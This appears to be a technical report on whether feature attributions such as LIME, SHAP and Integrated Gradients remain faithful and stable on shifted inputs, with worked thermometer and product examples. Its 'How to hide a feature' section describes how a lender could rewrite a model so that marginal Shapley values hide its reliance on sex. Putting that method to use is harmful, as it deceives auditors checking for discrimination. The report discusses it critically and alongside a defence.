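# Faithfulness and stability of feature attributions on shifted inputs

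## What does a feature attribution claim, and what counts as a shifted input?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It scores each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, by how much that feature contributed to the output. Dozens of methods for computing these scores have appeared over the past decade or so, because the models that predict best (deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees) have too many interacting parts for a person to follow. Developers use the scores to find faults in a model. A product can also show them to a doctor as the grounds for a recommendation, which makes their accuracy especially important.

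Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate feature attribution with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. In a version with invented numbers, the model's predicted probability of flu averages 0.30 over all patients and is 0.80 for this patient. The scores are +0.35 for sneezing, +0.25 for headache and −0.10 for no fatigue, which add up to the 0.50 difference between the two probabilities.

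Not every method produces scores that add up in this way. Those that do share a form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote down:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the feature's score, and $\phi_0$ is the output with nothing present. Using the formula requires a definition of "absent", since a patient always has some temperature and a pixel always has some colour. The formula also has no term for features that matter only in combination, so any joint effect must be divided among the individual scores.

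### Removing features

Removal-based methods remove features from the input and measure how the model's output changes. The simplest is occlusion, which slides a grey patch across a photograph and scores each region it covers. The score is the output on the original photograph, $f(x)$, minus the output with that region covered. The grey is the baseline value, which stands in for the removed feature. The patched photograph is a probe, an artificial input made only to be fed to the model.

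LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses many probes at once. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise (words, or patches of similar pixels), switches off random subsets of them, and runs the model on each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for the parts left on or off, $z$ is the corresponding altered input, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for probes closer to the original. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result readable, and those coefficients are the attribution. In their experiments on product reviews the three used 15,000 samples, which gives an idea of how much of the evidence behind one explanation can come from inputs that nobody ever wrote.

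SHAP borrows from game theory. In the early 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the joint winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee let the features be the players and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

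where $N$ is the set of all features. The factorials look worse than they are. Bring the features in one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all the orders.

A two-feature case that Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes this concrete. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, let the input be (1, 1), and let 0 stand for "absent". The output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. There are only two orders, so

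$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr] = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = \tfrac12$$

and $\phi_2$ is ½ as well. Occlusion, on the other hand, gives each feature a score of 1, because removing either one destroys the whole output; the scores total 2 although there was only 1 to explain. A LIME-style fit with equal weights on all four combinations finds slopes of ½ but an intercept of −¼, so its value for the original input is ¾ where the model's is 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive methods, only Shapley values match the model's output, give nothing to absent features and never lower a feature's score when its contribution grows.

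That proof takes $v$ as given, but choosing $v$ is the hard part. SHAP defines it as the model's expected output given the known features. This expectation is difficult to compute, so software usually approximates it by filling in the missing features as though they were independent of the known ones. The exact formula also needs $2^d$ values of $v$, so beyond about twenty features software has to sample.

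### Following the gradient

Gradient-based methods start from the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through a neural network computes this derivative for every pixel of an input image, and plotting the results gives a saliency map. Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, multiplies this derivative by the feature's value, much as a linear regression multiplies each coefficient by its feature's value.

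The trouble is that a derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so the plain gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the input:

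$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software typically approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

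For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient, and gradient times input (no baseline) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The model and the input are the same in both columns. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the first feature never changes, so it gets no credit. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can also disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, but they argue that their method is the only one of its class to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in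 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new versions. All these results take the baseline as given, however, and an attribution is incomplete without its baseline. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that no method is free of assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is not error but the result of using the same name for different quantities.

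### Faithful, plausible, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model arrives at its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model produced it. Stability is a third property, the degree to which the scores stay the same when the input or the model changes a little. One common measure is the largest change in the scores $\phi$ within a radius $r$ of the input $x$, $\sup_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$.

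Plausibility, faithfulness and stability can each occur without the other two. As an example of plausibility alone, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the better-looking highlights accompany correct answers. But the highlighted words are unconnected to the model's computation, and a second run would pick different ones.

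Stability alone is easy to achieve, for example by giving all the credit to the first word of every sentence. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards some of the signals on their way back through the network, comes close to this. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that the method's maps looked much as before. Since the maps barely changed when the learned weights were removed, they can hardly describe what the model learned.

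The plain gradient in a ReLU network, a very common kind of neural network, is faithful, at least in a narrow sense, but not stable. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means its input space is divided into regions with one linear formula in each. Within a region, the gradient is constant and equals the exact local slope, but it jumps at the border. A tiny change to the input can therefore change the whole attribution map, and in deep networks the gradients behave so much like random noise that a person may not be able to make sense of them.

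Jacovi and Goldberg list a common assumption in the field that would count this against the method: if a model gives similar outputs for two similar inputs, its reasoning was presumably similar, so faithful explanations should be similar too. The ReLU case weakens that inference because the slope itself jumps.

Researchers cannot compare an attribution with the model's true reasoning directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxy measurements that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore ask how faithful a method is and where, rather than whether it is faithful. A method might describe a model well on one region of inputs and badly on another.

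### What can shift

This report is concerned with regions of the input space that the training data did not cover. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the rule that links inputs to correct labels, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, which is still correctly labelled a dog even though the training photographs showed dogs on grass.

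Corruptions such as blur, noise or a failing sensor usually count as covariate shift too, for the same reason. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) classifies ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, as covariate shift. Corruption isn't always visible. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit.

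*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines concept shift as a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the relationship between inputs and outputs. Models of electricity demand are probably an example. They learn from the time of use, temperature and humidity, and Tamang and colleagues observe that they fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. This is concept shift if demand has changed for the same hour and weather.

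Some shifted inputs belong to none of the model's classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Terminology for them is inconsistent. Tamang and colleagues put new classes under "concept/semantic shift", while *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for them. New classes that resemble the old ones, as foxes resemble dogs, are generally harder to detect than dissimilar ones.

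These changes affect attributions in different ways. If only the rule changes, the inputs look the same and the model computes the same function, so the attribution is as faithful as before, even though the model is now wrong. A night-time street or a blurred scan, however, lies where few or no training examples constrained the function. The network still produces an output there, and an attribution might describe that extrapolation accurately. With the fox, the scores might correctly trace the output "dog" to the ears and the snout without indicating that a third option was missing.

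### The input and the probes

The probes can be shifted even when the input is not, and discussions of explanation and shift often confuse this problem with that of a shifted input.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a clear example. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. Every word comes from the training dictionary, but each explanation compares the model's output for that word with its output for the mask, which never occurred in the training data. The model's output for the mask depends largely on its starting weights and training settings.

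The product example has the same problem. Suppose the two features are equal in all the training data, both 0 or both 1. The probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then off the data manifold, the region where realistic data lie. Training could have produced $f = x_1$ just as well as $f = x_1x_2$, since the two functions agree on every training example. But with a zero baseline, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for $x_1$ and (½, ½) for $x_1x_2$. Each attribution is faithful to its own function, and they differ only because the functions differ at (1, 0), which is not in the training data.

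This may not make the explanation wrong. Hase and colleagues accept that, for a given trained model, replacing the feature did change the output. They object that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, when it partly reflects the accidents of training. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that some of the mixtures of input and baseline used in a Shapley calculation might be very unlike the training data, and speculated that this could distort the scores. Their own method has a similar difficulty, since its path from a black image to the input passes through unnaturally dim images. The plain gradient needs no probe other than the input.

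Occlusion computes $f(x) - f(\text{probe})$, where the probe is $x$ with grey patches over it. Even if $x$ is an ordinary photograph like those in the training data, the probe is unlike them. If $x$ is a shifted input, such as a street at night for a model trained on daytime scenes, both terms are outputs on images unlike the training data.

Shifted inputs are also where people would most like help, because a model's confidence can be unreliable there. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. For example, of the scans it labels "pneumonia" with 80% confidence, about 80% should show pneumonia. On scans from an unfamiliar machine, the model may still report 80% confidence but be right half the time.

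An attribution may expose the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", and crowd workers who saw explanations usually identified the classifier that would do better on the web pages. In another test, they deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards.

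In the newsgroup case, however, the explanations were of ordinary posts and exposed a problem before any shift had happened. The husky on snow shown to students did differ from the training photographs, but the flaw had been planted in the model and was easy to see once the explanation highlighted the snow. Evidence from a neighbouring field is less encouraging. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies explanations of a network's internal activity, not of its input features, and finds that they generally become less faithful on shifted inputs. A feature attribution divides up the model's output, so can it still help a person on inputs where the model's confidence in that output is no longer reliable?

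## Why do removal-based methods question the model about inputs it never saw?

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP cannot leave a feature out, so they replace its value and run the model on the modified input. Whether that input resembles anything in the training data depends on how the method chooses the replacement.

### Three ways to fill a gap

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put the usual rules into one formula. Let $S$ be the set of features that stay and $\bar S$ the set that goes. The output for the partial input is then an average,

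$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(x_{\bar S})}\bigl[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $q$ is the distribution that supplies the replacement values. The rules differ only in $q$. Baseline replacement always puts in the same value, such as grey for a pixel or zero for a number. Marginal replacement draws the missing values at random from the data, without regard to the features that stay. Conditional replacement also draws from the data, but only from cases that match the features that stay.

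Suppose a hospital's records include each patient's sex and whether they are pregnant, and an attribution method removes the sex of a pregnant woman. Baseline replacement might use the average, a value halfway between male and female that describes no patient. Marginal replacement draws the value from all patients, so about half of the resulting inputs describe pregnant men. Conditional replacement draws from pregnant patients only, so the value is always "female". The first two methods can create unrealistic inputs because they choose the new value without taking the remaining values into account. As Sarpong and Commey note, marginal and conditional replacement agree only if the features are independent, which they rarely are.

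The unrealistic rules persist because they are easy to apply. Baseline replacement needs one value per feature, and marginal replacement needs a sample of the data. Conditional replacement needs the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones. When data has many columns, hardly any two cases match exactly, so the software has to estimate these distributions with another model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the need to estimate them as the main drawback of the conditional approach.

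The literature has several names for the same things. Marginal replacement also goes by "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement by "observational" or "on-manifold".

### Three models that agree on the data

A small example shows what is at stake. Two thermometers sit on the same machine, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their readings, measured from the average temperature. In training they always agree, so $x_2 = x_1$, and both have mean zero. Consider three models:

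- A $= x_1$
- B $= x_2$
- C $= 2x_1 - x_2$

All three return the common reading on every training example, so we cannot tell them apart with any amount of such data. Each outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), but their Shapley values there differ under one rule and are identical under another.

| Model | Output at (1, 1) | Baseline 0 | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| B | 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
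| C | 1 | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With a baseline of 0, the calculation runs the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one thermometer reads warm and the other reads average, a combination that appeared in no training example. Model A returns 1 and 0 on these inputs, B returns 0 and 1, and C returns 2 and −1, which are the scores in the table. Marginal replacement gives the same scores here because the models are linear and the features have mean zero.

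Conditional replacement never runs the models on such inputs. If only one reading is known and it is 1, the other must also be 1, so the input is (1, 1) and every model returns 1. With neither reading known, the average output is 0. Whichever feature is added first therefore raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, state more generally that two models which agree on the data distribution receive the same conditional Shapley values, because the calculation evaluates them only on that distribution.

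### Traces of the training run

If we fit a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ by gradient descent, the random initial weights determine which of the three models we get. Since the two readings are always equal, every update moves both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings their sum to 1 but leaves their difference unchanged. Starting weights of (0.5, −0.5) lead to A, (−0.5, 0.5) lead to B, and (1.5, −1.5) lead to C. The baseline attributions at (1, 1) are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), respectively. Adding a small penalty on large weights shrinks the difference between the weights until both are close to 0.5.

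Hase and colleagues object to this leak in their example of the mask symbol. The penalty is part of what they call the model's prior, the preferences that the architecture and training settings build in before any data are used. The prior and the random seed also affect ordinary predictions, but the data constrain those predictions.

Hase and colleagues address this by also training the model on texts with words removed. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label, that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text-classification datasets. To check whether such inputs had become more familiar to the model, they removed random words from test inputs and measured accuracy. Models trained this way scored up to 22.9 points higher than ordinary ones.

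Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing a word from an ordinary model's input: replacing it with a mask symbol, blocking the network's attention to it, deleting it, setting its internal vector to zero, and averaging over substitutes proposed by a language model. The mask symbol and blocked attention gave the best accuracy. Zero vectors were as much as 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol on film reviews. Surprisingly, averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it comes closest to conditional replacement and should produce the most natural text. Accuracy may be a poor gauge here, because if 80% of a review is removed, a language model can fill the gaps to make a fluent review with the opposite verdict. The classifier would then be wrong about the original review even though it was reading ordinary text. After training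 on masked inputs, the differences among the methods they retested almost vanished.

Masked training also builds an estimate of the conditional average into the model, so nobody has to fit a separate model to fill the gaps. If the thermometer model is given a symbol for "missing" and trained on added copies such as (1, missing) with the label 1, it learns to return 1 for (1, missing), 1 for (missing, 1) and 0 when both are missing. The Shapley values at (1, 1) are then (0.5, 0.5) whatever the starting weights. This is the conditional answer, because the best prediction from a masked input is the average outcome given whatever is still visible. Hase and colleagues do not claim that masked training removes the seed's influence completely, and it produces a different model from the one that would otherwise have been used.

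### How to hide a feature

The choice among A, B and C can be an accident of the seed, but a person can also make it deliberately. Slack and colleagues made this point in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). By Lin and colleagues' account, someone can modify a model so that LIME and SHAP no longer reveal its reliance on a sensitive feature. The modified model can still behave like the original on all realistic data, because the probes mostly fall outside that data and the explanation depends on the model's behaviour there.

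In the example, let $x_1$ stand for a person's sex and $x_2$ for another column that tracks it perfectly. A lender can switch from A to B without changing any decision about a realistic applicant, yet the baseline score for sex falls from 1 to 0. Frye and colleagues give a general method for doing this: solve the relation among the features for the sensitive one, then substitute the result into the model.

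They also tried it on real data, training a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal Shapley value for sex was zero in the second version, but the conditional values were similar for both versions.

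Frye and colleagues conclude that the second model has the same gender bias as the first and that the marginal values hide it. This is persuasive for people like those in the data, since removing sex from the formula matters little if a lender's decisions follow sex as closely as before. It is less clear for someone whose sex and its stand-in point to opposite decisions. A and B then give opposite answers, so the outcome depends on whether the formula contains sex or the stand-in.

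### How far apart two explanations can be

Lin and colleagues turned these observations into bounds. Their Lemma 4 concerns two models $f$ and $f'$ whose outputs never exceed $B$ in size. Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of realistic inputs, let $\|f-f'\|_{\infty,\mathcal X}$ be the largest gap between the models on that set, and let $Q$ be the probability that a probe lands in it. For any set $S$ of known features,

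$$|f(x_S) - f'(x_S)| \;\le\; \|f-f'\|_{\infty,\mathcal X}\cdot Q \;+\; 2B\,(1-Q)$$

The first term covers the realistic probes, on which the models are close. The second covers the remaining probes, where we know only that the models' outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$ and so differ by at most $2B$.

Take $B = 1$ and two models that never differ by more than 0.01 on realistic inputs. If 20% of the probes are realistic, the bound is $0.01 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.8 = 1.602$, which is not much better than the bound of 2 that holds for any two models. If 95% are realistic, the bound drops to $0.0095 + 0.1$, or about 0.11, and almost all of that comes from the 5% of probes that are unrealistic. The data guarantee only that the difference is no larger than the bound. The models may differ by less, since they may happen to agree off the data too.

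Theorem 2 carries this over to the attributions:

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\|_2 \;\le\; h \cdot \|f-f'\|$$

With $d$ features, $h$ is $2\sqrt d$ for Shapley values and for removing one feature at a time. The gap on the right matters more. It is the largest gap on realistic inputs if the method uses conditional replacement, but the largest gap on any input, including those far from all the data, if it uses baseline or marginal replacement.

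For A and B at (1, 1), the gap on the data is 0, so their conditional attributions have to be equal, as they are. With a baseline of 0, all the probes lie in the square where both readings are between −1 and 1. The models differ there by up to 2, which gives a bound of $2\sqrt2 \times 2 \approx 5.7$. The actual distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1.4. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds describe worst cases and are often far too pessimistic. In an experiment with synthetic data and logistic regression, they built models that were close to each other on the data and found that conditional attributions did change less than the others. (Conditional replacement pays for this with weaker guarantees when the input, not the model, changes a little.)

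All of this assumes that the input to be explained lies in $\mathcal X$, as the paper states in its notation section, but a shifted input lies outside it. When all features are present, there is nothing to fill in, so the model is evaluated only on the input itself. If that input is unrealistic, $Q$ is 0 and Lemma 4 gives a bound of $2B$ under any replacement rule.

### When the thermometers disagree

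Suppose one of the two sensors fails, and the models receive (1, −1). The three models, whose outputs were identical until now, output 1, −1 and 3.

| Model | Output at (1, −1) | Baseline 0 | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| B | −1 | (0, −1) | (0.5, −1.5) |
| C | 3 | (2, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) |

The baseline scores still describe the formulas correctly. A's output of 1 comes from the first reading alone. The conditional scores attribute a half-degree drop in A's output to the second reading, which A does not use.

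The steps of the calculation show where this comes from. When only $x_2 = -1$ is known, conditional replacement relies on the training data and fills in $x_1 = -1$. On the probe (−1, −1), A returns −1, so the second reading seems to have pulled the output down from 0. When only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the probe is (1, 1) and A returns 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12\bigl(1-(-1)\bigr) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(-1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = -0.5$$

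Both probes are perfectly realistic. The trouble is that the rule fills each gap by means of a correlation that this very input violates.

The example also shows that Theorem 2 can fail without its condition. A and B are identical on the data, so their conditional attributions should be equal, but at (1, −1) they differ by 1.4.

In the conditional column, the first score exceeds the second by exactly 2 for all three models. Any model that agrees with them on the data, however complicated, gets $\phi_1 = 1 + f/2$ and $\phi_2 = f/2 - 1$ here, where $f$ is its output at (1, −1). This is because the rest of the calculation uses only realistic probes, on which all such models give the same outputs. A user who already knows the prediction can therefore learn something about the training data from the attribution, but nothing more about the model.

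With more features, the conditional rule can fail altogether. Suppose the data has a third column, humidity, and we remove it while keeping the two readings. The rule then needs the distribution of humidity among cases where one thermometer shows 1 and the other −1, but no such cases exist, so neither does the distribution. Software that has fitted a model of the data will usually still return a value by extrapolating from that model, which moves the problem of unrealistic inputs from the predictor to the model that fills in the removed features.

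Frye and colleagues report a test that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector learned to identify these outliers without error. Because the first five features make a point an outlier, a correct explanation should give them the five largest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal values failed because mixing features from different normal points creates new outliers, which left the calculation with no normal cases for comparison.

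These outliers broke a correlation, as (1, −1) does, and conditional replacement handled them well. But the data contained them, so the conditional distribution allowed for them, and Frye and colleagues knew that distribution exactly because they had written the formulas that generated the points. In the thermometer example, the equivalent would be a training set in which one sensor occasionally failed. The test is therefore good evidence for conditional replacement on rare inputs, but it has little bearing on kinds of input that the data did not contain.

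### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagreed about which of the two rules to use before anyone applied them to shifted inputs. One camp holds that an attribution should describe the function the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, proposed an axiom for this, called Dummy, which requires that a feature that never changes the output get a score of zero. Conditional Shapley values violate this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi also found these values highly sensitive to sparse data, and data are very sparse around shifted inputs. The other camp, which includes Frye and colleagues, replies that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is arbitrary and that an explanation should not depend on it.

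Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. They show the violation of Dummy on health-survey data from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with the features the model did use. Chen and colleagues see a possible benefit, since the same effect could expose a model that relies on a protected attribute through its correlates.

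Two more experiments represent the two purposes. In the first, a model predicts whether borrowers will default, and rejected applicants want to know what to change. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by Shapley value and changed as many as ten of them, one after another, to the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, but this result was nearly guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates what marginal values mean more than it tests them. For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when the feature is set to the average.

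The second experiment used the model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 than marginal values did when the model was a sparse regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. However, marginal values did about as well once the regression spread its weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. This suggests that someone who wants attributions that are true to the data can often get them by changing the model instead of the replacement rule.

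*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the right way to connect a model to a Shapley calculation a source of controversy. For shifted inputs, however, the two positions' conclusions are easier to compare.

Those who want to be true to the model can keep their rule. The main objection to it, that the probes lie off the data, is also weaker here, because the input now lies off the data too and the model's behaviour there is what needs explaining. But those who keep the rule should give up the idea that the scores show what the model learned. At (1, −1), the attribution (1, 0) describes A correctly, but training produced A only because of the starting weights it happened to have.

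Unrealistic probes also have limits. They show how the model behaves off the data only where the probes fall, and the shifted input may be elsewhere. Consider a fourth model, $x_1 - x_1x_2(x_1 - x_2)$. It agrees with A on all the training data and on every baseline probe, because the extra term is 0 when the readings are equal or either one is 0. But at (1, −1) it outputs 3, and its baseline scores are (2, 1), the same as C's, so two quite different functions receive the same explanation.

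Those who want attributions that are true to the data face a harder choice, because their data do not include the case at hand. They can withhold the attribution when the known features are jointly implausible, or they can re-estimate the conditional distribution from recent inputs. If the second sensor has been rewired so that $x_2 = -x_1$ from now on, the new distribution gives A the scores (0.5, 0.5) at (1, −1). These scores are consistent again, but computing them requires a good sample of shifted inputs, which is seldom available when the first ones arrive. They also still give half the credit to a reading that A does not use.

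On balance, the first camp has the better case for shifted inputs. Conditional replacement is useful because it ignores differences between models that don't affect their outputs on the data. On a shifted input, those differences determine the output, so a user who wants to know why this model gave this answer needs an explanation that can reflect them.

### Masked words in language models

Text has no neutral value like grey or zero, so researchers have studied unfamiliar inputs most closely in language models. Some models learn a mask symbol in their first round of training, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that these models are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of the words masked, while an attribution method or a test of one may mask nearly all of them. Further training on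 a specific task, normally without masks, can also erase what the model learned about the symbol.

Madsen and colleagues checked this with RoBERTa, a widely used masked language model. When every word of a text is masked, only its length is left, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. After ordinary training on the task, RoBERTa did worse. They then masked words in half of each training batch, at random rates from 0% to 100%, and left the other half intact. This closed the gap, and across 16 datasets the models lost no accuracy on complete texts. A statistical test on the network's internal activations also consistently classed masked texts as in-distribution, but only after this kind of training. They could not measure how much the attributions themselves improved, because their faithfulness metric also uses masks and is invalid for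 the ordinarily trained models.

Larger models that generate text show similar symptoms. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) tested whether the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, could tell sensible statements from nonsensical ones that differed by a few words. They kept the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, so the differing words must have mattered. When the model saw the sensible version, SHAP ranked those words above the rest in only 12% of cases. Activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of the model into another, did so in nearly 95%.

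Yeo and colleagues attribute SHAP's worse results to its unfamiliar word combinations. These may well explain much of the difference, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from other causes. Their version of patching swaps exactly the words at issue for their counterparts in the other statement, so it is given the right words in advance, while SHAP has to find them.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, doubt that the damage from masking is deep. They study the systematic bias that appears in a model's predictions when features are missing. In one example, an image model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but predicts "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant regions and leave the tumour fully visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs.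 They correct it without changing the model, by passing its output scores through one linear layer fitted to make the prediction on a masked input match the model's own prediction on the complete one. They tested this on medical images, on tables, and on medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered with some words replaced by a dummy string. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining on masked inputs did, with a tiny fraction of the computation, although retraining still did best on the brain scans.

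An easy correction of this kind would be very useful for models that outsiders cannot retrain. But the measure of bias that Sridhar and colleagues use can penalize a sensible model. If two classes are equally common and an input is completely blank, a model that must name a class has no evidence for either and may reasonably name the same one every time. Madsen and colleagues would pass that model, but Sridhar and colleagues would give it a large bias of 0.69, where 0 means none. A change in how often the model predicts each class is therefore partly a fault and partly what should happen when evidence disappears. The correction also learns from masked versions of ordinary inputs, and nothing ensures that the bias is the same on shifted ones.

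The most ambitious answer is to build masks into a language model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B, which they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs. The model learned to restore masked words throughout its training on more than a trillion words and word fragments, so the mask symbol came to mean "no information here". Its average benchmark results came within about 10% of those of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers count an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone removes a word (agreement) and the model has trained on removals of that kind (validity). Scores from fixed replacements in an ordinary model fail the second condition, because they measure how the model extrapolates.

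Recent tests of attributions for language models still replace parts of the input with padding symbols and blurred image regions (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026), blank spaces (*DMDIntel*, 2026) or end-of-text markers (*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, 2025). A generator can instead rewrite the passage. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that, unlike other replacements, rewritten texts stay familiar to the model and give consistent results across generators.

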